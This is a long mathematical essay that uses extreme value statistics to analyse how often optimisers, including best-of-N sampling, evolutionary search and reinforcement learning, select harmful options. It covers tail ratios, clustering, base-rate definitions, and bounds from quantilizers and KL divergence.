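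The type alone doesn't determine how often a bad option wins. The effect of a fixed mean advantage Δ depends on its size relative to aₙ, the random variation in the best score. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, calculate aₙ for several distributions. For exponential scores with an average of 1, aₙ stays at 1 regardless of the number of options, n. For Gaussian scores, it shrinks roughly as 1/√(2 ln n). For power-law scores, it grows in proportion to the best score.

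An advantage of half a standard deviation therefore ends up much larger than the random variation when scores are Gaussian. When they are exponential it always has the same size relative to the variation, and when they follow a power law it becomes negligible. Extra spread is more powerful, because it multiplies the best score instead of adding a constant to it. Beale and colleagues combine the two advantages in the expression

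(Δ + γbₘ) / aₙ

where m and n are the numbers of bad and good options. If this expression grows without limit, p tends to 1. (For power-law scores their appendix gives its limit as (1 + γ)ν[η/(1 − η)]^(1/ν). The factor 1 + γ should be γ, and with that correction the algebra does lead to the limiting probability they state.)

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies the same theorem to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N answers and a scoring system selects the one with the highest reward. The paper approximates the maximum reward in each competing group of answers to explain how accuracy changes as N grows. It argues that the three types cover most reward distributions. The types describe the shape of the maximum's distribution, but predicting which group will contain the highest-reward answer also requires the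 constants aₙ and bₙ.

### A shorter route to the odds ratio

One can also find the limiting odds ratio without using the three types. Let G(x) be the share of good options that score above x, and B(x) the share of bad options that do. If B(x) / G(x) tends to a number c as x rises, the limiting value of Υ is c.

To see why, suppose a cutoff starts above every score and moves down. The optimiser picks the first option the cutoff reaches. If we measure time by nG(x), the expected number of good options above the cutoff, then the cutoff reaches good options at random times, at an average rate of one per unit of time.

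The expected number of bad options above the same cutoff is mB(x), which is close to c × m/n times the clock reading when the cutoff is high in the tail. Bad options therefore appear at a rate of c × m/n, which equals cη/(1 − η).

The wait for the first good option and the wait for the first bad option both follow exponential distributions. When two such waits run independently, the odds that one ends before the other are the ratio of their rates. The odds of a bad pick are therefore

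p / (1 − p) = c × η / (1 − η)

and dividing by the base-rate odds leaves Υ = c.

For example, suppose the base rate is 10% and c is 2. Good options arrive at rate 1 and bad ones at rate 2 × 1/9, or 2/9, so the chance that a bad one comes first is 2/9 divided by 11/9, or about 18%. If the ratio of the tails grows without limit, p tends to 1 because bad options arrive increasingly faster than good ones, and if the ratio falls to zero, so does p.

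The ratio of the tails is similar to the likelihood ratio L(x) used earlier, except that L(x) compares the two groups at a score of exactly x instead of above x. If L(x) tends to a limit, the ratio of the tails tends to the same limit.

The argument is approximate in two ways when the search is finite. The ratio of the tails may not have reached c, and the options do not arrive at perfectly random moments, because their number is fixed. The second error is tiny, and *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) puts it at the order of log(n)/n for the best of n Gaussian scores. The much larger errors in the Gaussian case come from approximating the result with the Gumbel formula, which the clock argument does not use.

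### The limits for different score distributions

The table gives the limit of Υ when bad scores are a shifted and stretched copy of good ones. The middle column covers a mean advantage only (Δ > 0, γ = 0), and the right-hand column covers extra spread, with or without a mean advantage.

| Distribution of good scores | Δ only | γ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | no limit | no limit |
| Gaussian | no limit | no limit |
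| Exponential with rate 1 | e^Δ | no limit |
| Lognormal | 1 | no limit |
| Power law | 1 | (1 + γ)^ν |

"No limit" means that Υ grows for ever and p tends to 1 for any fixed base rate. (In the bounded case, the stretch has to raise the ceiling.)

The first row is the simplest to explain. If the scores have a ceiling that is slightly higher for bad options, a large search will almost certainly pick a bad one. Suppose good scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and bad scores between 0.05 and 1.05. Each bad option then has a 5% chance of scoring above 1, which no good option can do. With 10,000 options and a base rate of 1%, there are 100 bad options, and the chance that none of them scores above 1 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so p is over 99%. The mean advantage of bad options here is only 0.17 standard deviations, whereas Gaussian scores with an advantage of 0.5 gave a p of 6% for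 the same search.

For exponential scores with rate 1, the share above x is e^(−x). Raising the bad scores by Δ changes their share to e^(−x + Δ), so the ratio of the bad tail to the good tail, Υ, is e^Δ at every high score. If Δ is 0.5, Υ is 1.65. With a base rate of 1%, the chance of a bad pick, p, then levels off at about 1.6%, and making the search a million times larger doesn't raise it further.

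The logarithms of lognormal scores are Gaussian. A fixed shift Δ hardly changes the logarithm of a high score, so it has no effect in the limit. Multiplying every score by 1 + γ adds ln(1 + γ) to its logarithm, so extra spread in a lognormal distribution has the same effect as a mean advantage in a Gaussian one.

For a power law, the share of good options above x is proportional to x^(−ν). The share of bad ones is proportional to [(x − Δ)/(1 + γ)]^(−ν), and Δ becomes irrelevant once x is large enough. What remains is

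Υ* = (1 + γ)^ν

where the star marks the limit. If ν is 7, Υ* is about 1.4 for a γ of 0.05 and about 17 for a γ of 0.5. With a base rate of 1%, those values correspond to a p of 1.4% and 15%.

Heavier power-law tails mean a smaller Υ*. If ν is between 1 and 2, the range Newman found for most natural power laws, and bad scores are 20% more spread out, Υ* is between 1.2 and 1.44. If ν is 20 and bad scores are twice as spread out, Υ* is about a million, so a power law with a steep tail offers little protection.

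(Exponential, lognormal and Pareto scores are all positive, so stretching them away from zero also raises their average. A bad group with γ > 0 and Δ = 0 does have a higher average score in these three cases, unlike in the Gaussian case.)

*An Unethical Optimization Principle* claims in its abstract that p tends to 1 "unless returns are fat-tailed", but the table shows two exceptions. With a pure mean advantage, p stays well short of 1 for exponential scores and returns to the base rate for lognormal ones, though neither distribution is fat-tailed in the paper's sense, which covers only power laws. The main text correctly requires γ > 0 for both distributions.

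Fat tails don't guarantee safety either. The table is for groups with the same tail index. If good scores have a ν of 4 and bad scores a ν of 3, the ratio of the bad tail to the good tail grows in proportion to x, and p tends to 1. If the indexes are the other way round, p tends to 0. When the indexes differ, the averages and spreads don't affect these limits. Beale and colleagues mention this case in their appendix, but their advice to regulators, which starts with a check for fat tails in the observed returns, doesn't take it into account. The combined returns could look reassuringly fat-tailed because of the bad options alone.

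### The limits against simulated searches

The simulations described earlier also covered Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. Its parameter, the number of degrees of freedom, is the ν of the tail. Beale and colleagues used 12 degrees of freedom for a steep power law and 4 for a heavier one. Each search had 10,000 options and a base rate of 10%. The table shows how often a bad option won, with the limit for an infinite search in brackets:

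| Scores | No advantage | Δ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10.2% (10%) | 41.4% (100%) | 54.0% (100%) | 86.8% (100%) |
| t, ν = 12 | 9.8% (10%) | 20.4% (10%) | 33.7% (49.8%) | 50.1% (49.8%) |
| t, ν = 4 | 9.7% (10%) | 11.8% (10%) | 17.9% (18.7%) | 20.7% (18.7%) |

With 4 degrees of freedom, the searches have nearly reached their limits. For γ = 0.2, Υ* is 1.2⁴, or 2.07. With a base rate of 10%, the paper's formula then limits the chance of a bad pick to 18.7%, less than a percentage point from the simulated 17.9%. The paper gives a limit of about 15% for this case, which appears to be an error.

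With 12 degrees of freedom, the limits are a poor guide to a search of 10,000. In the column with Δ = 0.5, p is twice its limiting value. The mean advantage should have washed out, but that takes enormous scores. The likelihood ratio rises to about 2.6 at a score of 3.7 and then declines towards 1. To get within 10% of 1, the winner would need a score of about 68, which takes something like 10¹⁶ options. (These figures come from the formula for the t distribution.)

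In the column for γ = 0.2, the error is in the opposite direction, and p still has some way to rise. The close match in the last column, 50.1% against 49.8%, is a coincidence, because the remaining effect of Δ offsets the part of the effect of γ that has not yet appeared.

The heavier the tail, the sooner the limit applies. This explains an apparent conflict in the paper, which reports that fat-tailed distributions reach their limits "quite rapidly" but that the limit in one figure, which uses 12 degrees of freedom, is "approached rather slowly".

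### How large a search has to be

We can't tell from a limit of 1 how soon p gets close to it. The next table gives Υ at a base rate of 1% for three settings in which Υ has no upper limit. The logarithms of the lognormal scores have a standard deviation of 1.

| Options examined, S | Gaussian, Δ = 0.5 | Gaussian, γ = 0.2 | Lognormal, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 9 | 2.0 |
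| 1 million | 10 | 37 | 2.4 |
| 1 trillion | 31 | about 7,000 | 3.6 |

In the lognormal column, p is only 3.5% after a trillion options. A power law with a ν of 7 and the same extra spread has an Υ* of 1.2⁷, or about 3.6, which matches the lognormal Υ at that point. So a search of a trillion options can carry the same risk whether p would eventually approach 100% or level off below 4%.

The difference between the two Gaussian columns is just as striking. How many options does a search need before a bad pick becomes as likely as a good one? With a base rate of 1%, the answers are roughly:

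- 10²⁰ options for a mean advantage of 0.5 alone,
- 20 million options for an extra spread of 20% alone,
- 100,000 options for both together.

A computer scoring a billion options per second would take a fiftieth of a second to score 20 million options, but about 3,000 years to score 10²⁰. For Gaussian scores, whether a bad pick can become nearly certain in practice therefore depends almost entirely on γ.

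Beale and colleagues give two very different rates for the growth of Υ with Gaussian returns. In the text, they write that it grows "roughly as log S". Next to the figure, they write that it "appears to be ultimately log-linear in log S", which means that log Υ plotted against log S is a straight line, so Υ grows as a power of S. If Υ grew as log S, it would double between a million options and a trillion, but in the table's middle column it rises almost 200-fold.

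Each description fits part of the evidence. For the pure mean advantage, Υ grows roughly as log S for searches of up to a million, with Υ/log₁₀ S between 1.5 and 1.7. By a trillion, that ratio has risen to 2.6, and the growth is closer to exp(Δ√(2 ln S)), which is eventually faster than any power of log S but slower than any positive power of S.

With extra spread, Υ does grow as a power of S, apart from slowly varying factors. As long as bad picks are rare, the power is

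1 − 1/(1 + γ)²

or 0.31 for γ = 0.2, which makes Υ about four times larger for every hundredfold increase in S. Once bad options win most of the time, they also push up the score that a good option has to beat, and the power rises to (1 + γ)² − 1, or 0.44. (Both powers follow from the ratio of the Gaussian tails.)

The preprint of *An Unethical Optimization Principle* suggests that if you know the limiting values, it may not matter whether S is 10⁶ or 10²⁶. This is true for power-law scores with a heavy enough tail. But for Gaussian scores with an advantage of 0.5 and a base rate of 1%, p is 9% at 10⁶ and about two thirds at 10²⁶, and neither is close to the limit of 1.

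The published paper's practical advice needs similar caution. It tells owners and regulators to check whether the observed returns are fat-tailed, and warns that if they are not, the optimal strategies are likely to be unethical "whatever the value of η". Gaussian scores are not fat-tailed, yet a search of 10,000 options with such scores, a base rate of 1% and a mean advantage of 0.5 has only a 6% chance of a bad pick. The warning is a sensible reason to look more closely, but it cannot replace a calculation for the actual size of the search.

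### Why the Gumbel formula is a poor tool for this

Limits can mislead in the Gaussian case because Υ grows slowly, and also because Gaussian maxima approach their limiting distribution slowly. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett, who first identified the three types in 1928, noted this "extreme slowness", according to *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013). Peter Hall proved in 1979 that even with the best choice of aₙ and bₙ, the largest error in the probabilities shrinks no faster than 1/log n.

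In *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, Lei, Ma and Tian (2025) show that with the constants textbooks normally use, the worst error shrinks even more slowly, like (log log n)² / (16e log n).

The Gumbel formula becomes accurate only slowly as the search grows. For 10,000 Gaussian scores, the constants centre the Gumbel distribution at 3.74, and the formula gives a 36.8% chance that the best score lies below that. The true chance is 39.6%. For a trillion scores, the centre moves to 7.04 and the formula again gives 36.8%, while the true chance is 38.3%. Making the search 100 million times larger reduces the error only from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

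Beale and colleagues simplify the constants further by taking √(2 ln n) as the typical best score, but Vivo shows that ln(4π ln n) / (2√(2 ln n)) must be subtracted from it. For 10,000 options, that lowers the typical score from 4.29 to 3.74. The subtracted term shrinks as n grows, but the spread aₙ shrinks faster, so the error grows without limit when measured in units of the spread.

None of this changes the table of limits. A fixed advantage becomes infinitely large relative to aₙ with or without the correction. But plugging S into the Gumbel formula is a poor way to estimate p for a real search. The exact integral and the ratio of the tails at a realistic winning score both avoid the problem.

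### When penalties have a tail of their own

All the limits so far assume that the distribution of bad options' scores is a shifted and stretched copy of the distribution for good options. Adding a hidden cost to the net value does not quite produce such a copy, and in the far tail the shape of the hidden-cost distribution can matter more than Δ and γ.

Suppose net values in both groups follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and hidden costs are independent of them and follow an exponential distribution with mean 0.5. Most bad options then have a small hidden cost, while a few have a very large one. Bad scores average 0.5 higher than good ones and are about 12% more spread out, so the copy that matches them has Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.12.

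At high scores, the share of bad options above x is close to e^(2 − 2x). The share of good ones falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), which is much faster. The ratio has no limit, so bad options win outright in a large enough search. The copy leads to the same conclusion but gets there more slowly. For a base rate of 1%, numerical integration gives:

| Options examined, S | p, shifted and stretched copy | p, exponential hidden costs |
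|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16% | 31% |
| 1 million | 43% | 96% |

The two bad groups have the same average and standard deviation. An auditor who estimated Δ and γ from a random sample of options and put them into the standard model would be wrong by a factor of two at both search sizes.

The winners also differ from typical bad options. If a bad option wins with a score of 4.2, its hidden cost is about 2.2 on average, more than four times the average for the bad group. By the first premise, an option that will eventually cost its owner a great deal looks very profitable beforehand, so a large search favours the options with the heaviest penalties. (This depends on the premise, which is especially doubtful for extreme penalties.)

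With exponential net values, varying penalties make less difference than the standard model implies. Suppose net values have rate 1 and the independent hidden penalties C are again exponential, with an average of 0.5. The ratio of the tails then tends to the average of e^C, which is 2, even though the copy has γ > 0 and the table of limits therefore predicts that Υ grows without limit. A constant hidden penalty of 0.5 would give 1.65, so the variation raises the limit only a little. If the average hidden penalty is 1 or more, the average of e^C is infinite and Υ does grow without limit.

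When net values have a power-law tail and penalties have any thinner tail, such as an exponential one, Υ tends to 1. The largest net values dwarf every penalty, so the tails of the good and bad scores become indistinguishable. With a ν of 4 and penalties that make bad scores 20% more spread out overall, Υ still tends to 1, although (1 + γ)^ν gives 2.07. This happens whether or not penalties and net values are independent, as long as net values have the same distribution in both groups. It extends the earlier result for penalties with a ceiling.

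Υ stays above 1 in the limit only if the penalties have a power-law tail at least as heavy as that of the net values. If penalties and net values are independent and have the same ν, Υ tends to 1 plus the ratio of their tail weights (the constants that multiply x^(−ν)). If the penalties have the heavier tail, a bad option is certain to be picked in the limit. Beale and colleagues do not derive these results, which follow from the equation for A and standard facts about sums of heavy-tailed variables. Fat-tailed returns therefore protect the owner only if the penalties' tails are no heavier, while writers on Goodhart's law, who study how measures fail when people optimise for them, treat heavy tails in a score's error as the dangerous case.

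There is little evidence about the tail of C. The Financial Times tally of bank fines suggests that penalties are uneven. The two largest of its 11 categories made up at least 45% of the total, since payment protection insurance came only second. But each category covers a whole type of misconduct, combining many decisions by many banks. Estimating the tail would require the expected penalty for each option a bank could have chosen, including those it rejected.

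## What changes when options resemble one another or the search is not random?

The limits for large searches assume that the optimiser draws every option independently, but real optimisers seldom do. Two pricing rules that differ by a penny in one surcharge have nearly the same score, and a system that has found a promising rule usually tries small changes to it next. Resemblance between options mostly makes a search act like one over fewer options. Building on the best option so far is more dangerous, because it can make a bad pick almost certain even where bad options are rare and the tails are heavy.

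### How many options there really are

Suppose an insurer's system examines 10,000 rules that form 1,000 families of ten near-copies. The best score is then typically that of 1,000 independent draws, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.85. If 1% of the families are bad, scores are Gaussian, and bad rules have the usual advantage of half a standard deviation, the probability p that the selected rule is bad is about 4% instead of 6%.

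Even a search over infinitely many options may include only a limited number of independent chances. When particle physicists look for a new particle of unknown mass, they search a continuous range of masses, and a random fluctuation anywhere in that range could pass for a signal. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. Neighbouring masses are tested against almost the same data, so their results rise and fall together. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, simulated such a search and found that it behaved like a search of about 5.6 independent regions.

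The count also depends on the height of the score. By Gross and Vitells' formula, a fluctuation of three standard deviations is about 22 times as likely somewhere in that range as at one fixed mass, and a fluctuation of five standard deviations is about 36 times as likely. These factors are the effective numbers of independent masses at each height, although the range contains infinitely many masses.

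The preprint of *An Unethical Optimization Principle* similarly points out that S may have an "effective upper bound" even when the space of strategies is infinite. If it does, p stops rising once the search has covered the space, whatever limit it would approach with independent draws.

Some correlation doesn't shrink the search. If a mild winter raises the profit of every pricing rule by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026), on choosing the best of many trading strategies, likewise describes a form of correlation that doesn't change which strategy ranks first.

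A shared influence can lead an auditor to underestimate Δ, though. Suppose the weather accounts for three quarters of the variance in scores, and the auditor pools scores from many years. The bad rules then appear to have an advantage of 0.5 standard deviations. But the optimiser chooses among rules within a single year, when the weather is the same for all of them and only the remaining quarter of the variance separates their scores. This halves the standard deviation, so the advantage doubles to 1. For 10,000 Gaussian scores and a base rate of 1%, p is then about 24%, not the 6% that the pooled estimate implies.

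### Measuring resemblance at the top

Ordinary correlation describes how scores move together over their whole range, but an optimiser's choice depends on the highest scores. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* therefore suggests a measure called χ (chi), the chance that one score is extreme given that another is. "Extreme" might mean in the top 5%, though strictly χ is the limit of this chance as that percentage shrinks to zero.

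Suppose χ is 0.6 at the 5% level. Each of two options has a 5% chance of an extreme score, and both have one 0.6 × 5 = 3% of the time. At least one does so 5 + 5 − 3 = 7% of the time, 1.4 times the chance for a single option. In general, the pair is about as likely to produce an extreme score as 2 − χ independent options. That number ranges from one, if their extremes always coincide, to two, if they never do.

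Applying this to a whole space requires a measure of distance between options. Plotting χ against distance gives the extremogram, which *The extremogram* (2010) introduced for time series. *Asymptotic Properties of the Empirical Spatial Extremogram* (Cho, 2014) extends the idea to points in space and applies it to rainfall in Florida. The plot is 1 at zero distance, and the distance at which it levels off near zero shows how far apart two options must be before their high scores are unrelated.

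Beale and colleagues tried this on an artificial space, the line from 0 to 1,000. They drew independent Gaussian scores at the 1,001 whole-number points and joined them with straight lines to score the points in between. They then estimated χ at the 5% level from the scores at steps of 0.1. In all four simulated functions, χ fell sharply with distance and became negligible beyond about 1. They conclude that scores two units apart, or perhaps one, are independent at extreme levels.

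A line made of straight pieces always peaks at one of the points that the pieces connect, so its maximum here is exactly the maximum of 1,001 independent Gaussians. Sampling every two units would give only about 500 independent scores, but this undercount hardly matters here. Doubling the number of options from 500 to 1,000 raises the typical best score by 0.2, which for Δ = 0.5 raises the odds of a bad pick by about a tenth.

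Measuring χ at the 5% level can mislead more seriously. For two Gaussian scores with a correlation of 0.9, numerical integration gives a χ of about 0.64 at that level but only 0.26 at the one-in-a-million level, and χ tends to zero as the level becomes more extreme. Options that look like near-duplicates in the top 5% can therefore be almost independent when competing for first place in a search of a million. *Estimating Extremal Dependence in Univariate and Multivariate Time Series via the Extremogram* (2011) warns that one cannot always replace the value at a finite threshold with its limit, and may not want to. The relevant threshold for an optimiser is the score that the winning option is likely to have.

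### When the bad options cluster

Extreme value theory has a single number for this kind of crowding, the extremal index θ (theta). Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, define it for a sequence in which every value has the same distribution F. The chance that the largest of n values lies below a high level u is then about

F(u)^(nθ)

so the sequence has the same maximum as nθ independent draws. Under fairly broad conditions, 1/θ is the average size of a cluster of extreme values. In one of their examples, each value is the largest of three neighbouring random numbers. A single large number then shows up three times in a row, and θ is 1/3.

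Heavy tails make clusters larger. In a chain where each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise, θ is 1, so the very highest values occur singly. If the noise instead comes from a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the formula in Buriticá and colleagues' paper gives a θ of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34, and extremes come in clusters of about three. A huge value in the heavy-tailed chain comes from one huge shock, whose effect persists in the values after it.

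What matters for the chance of a bad pick is whether bad options cluster more than good ones. Recall the argument in which a cutoff moves down through the scores and stops at the first option it reaches. If the options come in clusters, it reaches clusters instead, and the rates change to θ_bad × m and θ_good × n. Provided that the good and bad clusters are independent, the limit of the odds ratio becomes

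Υ = c × θ_bad / θ_good

where c is the limiting ratio of the two tails. (This is a derivation from the model. Beale and colleagues do not treat the two groups separately.)

Suppose 100 of the insurer's 10,000 rules are bad, and the good ones are all independent. The bad rules use the customer's name in ten different ways, with ten near-copies of each, so their effective number is 10 and their effective share is 0.1% instead of 1%. With an advantage of 0.5, the optimiser's probability p of picking a bad rule is about 0.6%, lower than the 1% for a random choice.

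The good rules could just as well come in tens instead, while each bad rule exploits a different loophole. Then 100 bad rules compete with the equivalent of 990 good ones, and p is about 32%, although the base rate is still 1%. An auditor could not tell these two insurers apart from η, Δ and γ alone, even knowing all three exactly.

Estimating θ for real strategies is difficult because the theory assumes that the scores behave alike throughout the sequence. Beale and colleagues expect the pattern to vary across a strategy space, where moving a fixed distance has no clear meaning. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) cites earlier work on how hard it is to define an extremal index in such cases. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) describes a rougher method from finance, an algorithm that groups similar trading strategies and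 uses the groups to estimate how many independent trials the best result was selected from.

### One change to the leader

The resemblance discussed so far comes from the space of options itself. A search can also create resemblance by building new options from those that have already done well.

Beale and colleagues remark that a slight tweak could presumably make any ethical strategy more profitable but unethical. Suppose a system draws 1,000 good rules at random, finds the best, and then tries one such tweak of it, a bad variant that scores 1% higher. If the original rule's score is positive, the system is certain to select the variant, even though only 1 of the 1,001 rules it examined is bad.

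The calculation does not use the tails. By comparison, a single bad rule could be drawn independently, with a score that follows the same power law as the good ones but stretched by 1%. If ν is 2, Υ is 1.01², or about 1.02, and this bad rule wins about 0.1% of the time. It has the same 1% advantage as the variant, but it must first land near the top by chance, while the variant starts there because it keeps everything that made the leader good.

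Heavy tails widen the difference between independent sampling and a search that tries variants. With a power law, the leader usually scores well above the rest. If ν is 2, it beats the runner-up by more than 41% half of the time. Under independent sampling, an unrelated rule with a small advantage is unlikely to close this gap, so heavy tails protect the owner. When the search tries variants, the gap leaves the leader's own variants as the only serious rivals, so the protection depends on independent sampling.

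The argument holds only if a profitable bad variant exists and the search finds it. For example, a pricing system that has no access to names cannot discriminate by name. And if the leader has one bad variant in a space of a trillion rules, a random sample of a million rules has a one-in-a-million chance of including it, while a system that tries every small change to the leader is certain to find it.

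### Searches that learn from their own results

**Hill climbing** repeats the step just described. The system makes a small change to its current rule, keeps the change if the score goes up, and continues from there. Suppose each improvement has a 5% chance of turning a good rule bad, and no later improvement reverses this because removing the bad feature would lower the score. The chance that the rule is still good after k improvements is 0.95^k. After 14 improvements the rule is more likely to be bad than good, and after 50 there is a 92% chance that it is bad.

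The assumption that a constant 5% of improvements are bad may be too low, because good improvements run out. Once a climber has reached the best good rule within reach, it can improve further only by making the rule bad, so the share of bad improvements rises to 100% near the top. If no bad improvement is available either, the climber stops at a good rule.

In **evolutionary search**, the system keeps a population of options, discards the low scorers and fills the gaps with modified copies of the survivors. Take 10,000 rules, of which 1% are bad, with Gaussian scores and an advantage of 0.5. In each round the system keeps the top tenth and makes ten altered copies of each survivor. Assume that copies of bad rules are bad, copies of good rules are good, and the alterations spread the scores out again as before, around a higher average. The share of bad rules among the survivors then grows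 as follows:

| Rounds of selection | Share bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 56% |
| 8 | 89% |
| 10 | 98% |

Ten rounds require 100,000 scores. If the system had drawn 100,000 rules independently and kept the best, p would have been about 7%. Each round of selection on its own is mild, and only slightly more than doubles the odds that a rule is bad. But the next round starts from the raised share, so the factors multiply. (Copies that can lose the bad feature would slow this down.)

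**Reinforcement learning** trains a system by making actions more probable if they earned a high reward. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each option by exp(tA) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For Gaussian scores with equal spread, this raises the average score in each group by t standard deviations and multiplies the odds of a bad option by exp(tΔ). If t is 4 and Δ is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so a system that initially produced bad options 1% of the time now does so about 7% of the time. If someone then takes the best of many samples from the trained system, the calculation has to start from this new base rate of about 7%.

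This kind of training also makes S hard to determine, because nobody lists the options it has passed over. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in physics. A flexible machine-learning model fitted once to all the data may in effect search as large a space as a whole programme of conventional analyses, and the standard formulas do not account for that search.

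**Language-model proposals** can be used in either type of search. A program might request 1,000 pricing rules from a model, score them and keep the best. If every request uses the same prompt, the options are independent draws from one distribution, and the earlier formulas apply. The distribution depends on the model's training and the prompt's wording, so a request for "aggressive" pricing could have a much higher base rate of bad rules than a request for "fair" pricing. If the program includes the best rules so far in each prompt and requests a better one, it is hill climbing with larger steps.

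### Which distribution defines the base rate?

"One option in a million is bad" has meaning only if we specify how options are drawn. Suppose an insurer may choose any surcharge from £1 to £1,000, and the law forbids surcharges above £500. If every amount is equally likely, the base rate of bad options is 50%. If equal ratios are equally likely, so that the range from £1 to £2 has the same probability as the range from £500 to £1,000, the base rate is 10%, even though the options and the law are the same.

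The difference can be enormous for text. A program that picks each character at random from 26 letters and a space has about a 1 in 4 × 10²⁸ chance of producing a particular harmful instruction of 20 characters. Almost everything it produces is gibberish, which counts as good because it harms nobody. A trained language model produces meaningful sentences, and with some prompts it might write a harmful instruction once in a thousand attempts.

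The chance of selecting a bad option depends on how common bad options are among those that could win, not among all random texts, because gibberish is never selected. Suppose one random text in 10²⁸ describes a working pricing rule, and a tenth of the working rules are bad. Only one random text in 10²⁹ then describes a bad working rule, but any search that finds a working rule has at least a 10% chance of ending with a bad one, provided that bad rules score no worse than good ones.

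For the same reason, one can make η as low as one likes by adding harmless, useless options. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 rules were bad and p was about 6%. Adding 990,000 useless rules that all lose money lowers the base rate η from 1% to 0.01% but leaves the winner, and so p, unchanged. Υ rises from about 6 to about 600, although the optimiser's choice is the same. A low η or a high Υ therefore means little unless it is reported with the other figure and the underlying distribution.

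Physicists must similarly decide which searches to count before they correct for the look-elsewhere effect. Grosso and colleagues note that a graduate student might count only the range of one analysis, while the head of a laboratory could count every analysis at every experiment, so a fluctuation that impresses the student is unremarkable to the head. They ask analysts to state which scope they used and regard a corrected result as incomplete without that statement, but they do not claim that any one scope is correct.

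For an optimiser, a better choice is the distribution it actually draws from, at least when it draws its options independently. A search that learns has no single such distribution. In the evolutionary example, the figure is 1% for the first population and 98% for the last set of survivors. We could still define η by the starting distribution, but Υ would then measure the whole history of the search, and neither the number of options examined nor the tails of the initial scores would determine it. Some methods rely on a "trusted" distribution of actions to limit the damage from optimisation, and *Embedded Agency* raises the related question of where that distribution would come from. One candidate is a sample of past human decisions, but a low rate of harm in that sample is weak evidence about a search that has since moved away from it.

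## How tightly does the base rate bound the chance of a bad pick?

A low base rate guarantees a low chance of a bad pick, p, only if something limits how far the optimiser departs from random choice. The limit can be on the number of options it draws, how selective it is, or how much more common bad options become among high scorers. It can also be on the KL divergence, an average measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Each limit gives an upper bound on p.

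The table shows the bounds when one option in 10,000 is bad. K is the strength of the optimisation, and the last column uses the KL divergence of a search that keeps the best of K draws.

| K | Best of K draws | Random pick from the top 1/K | Likelihood ratio at most K | KL divergence of best-of-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 47% |
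| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 50% | 92% |

### Limiting the draws, the selectivity or the likelihood ratio

A system that keeps the best of N independent draws can pick a bad option only if it has drawn one. All N draws are good with probability (1 − η)^N, so

p ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^N ≤ Nη

p is at most 1 − (1 − η)^N, which it reaches when every bad option outscores every good one. This bound holds for both thin and heavy tails, but it can be very loose. If scores are Gaussian and bad options average half a standard deviation higher, the best of 10,000 draws is bad only about 0.06% of the time, while the bound is 63%.

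The simpler bound, Nη, holds even if the draws aren't independent, as long as each one has a probability η of being bad. It fails for searches that use earlier results to choose later options, such as hill climbing, because the later options no longer come from the distribution that defines η.

Keeping N small may cost little. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the best of N draws beats a single fresh draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time. That is 99% for N = 100, so a search of 10,000 can add less than one percentage point, while the bound on p rises from 1% to 63%. (A win rate ignores the size of the win. For Gaussian scores, the larger search still raises the typical best score from 2.51 to 3.85.)

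A quantilizer is less greedy. It ranks the options by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Options in that fraction have a total probability of q under the base distribution, and the quantilizer scales this up to 1, which multiplies each option's probability by 1/q. Options outside the top fraction get zero. Bad options started with a total probability of η, so

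p ≤ η/q

The third bound comes from the scores. If the draws are independent and the likelihood ratio L(x) never exceeds some number c, the odds ratio Υ cannot exceed c, however many options the system examines.

Only some distributions have such a ceiling. It is e^Δ for the exponential scores and about 2.6 for the t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom and Δ = 0.5. A ceiling of 2.6 keeps p below 0.03% at this base rate. Gaussian scores with Δ above zero have no ceiling, but an owner can create one by treating all scores above 5 as tied and choosing among the tied options at random. With Δ = 0.5, bad options are about 12 times as likely as good ones to score above 5, so Υ cannot exceed 12 with this rule.

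### Limiting the KL divergence

Developers who train a language model to earn high rewards usually penalise it for moving away from the original model, and they measure the movement by KL divergence. If B(a) is the probability of option a under the base distribution and P(a) its probability after optimisation, then

KL = Σ P(a) ln[P(a) / B(a)]

This is the logarithm of the factor by which optimisation changes each option's probability, averaged over the options the optimised system picks. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

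To get a bound on p, sort the options into good and bad and ignore every other difference between them. Merging options in this way can never increase the divergence, a fact called the data processing inequality. What remains is the divergence between a coin that lands on "bad" with probability p and one that does so with probability η. If the whole divergence is at most D, then

p ln(p/η) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − η)] ≤ D

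and one can solve for the largest p numerically.

For best-of-N, the divergence has a simple formula. Describe each option by u, the share of the base distribution that scores below it. The density of the winner's u is N u^(N−1), and that of a random option's u is 1, so the logarithm of the ratio is ln N + (N − 1) ln u. The average of ln u for the winner is −1/N, which gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

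For N = 100 this comes to 3.6.

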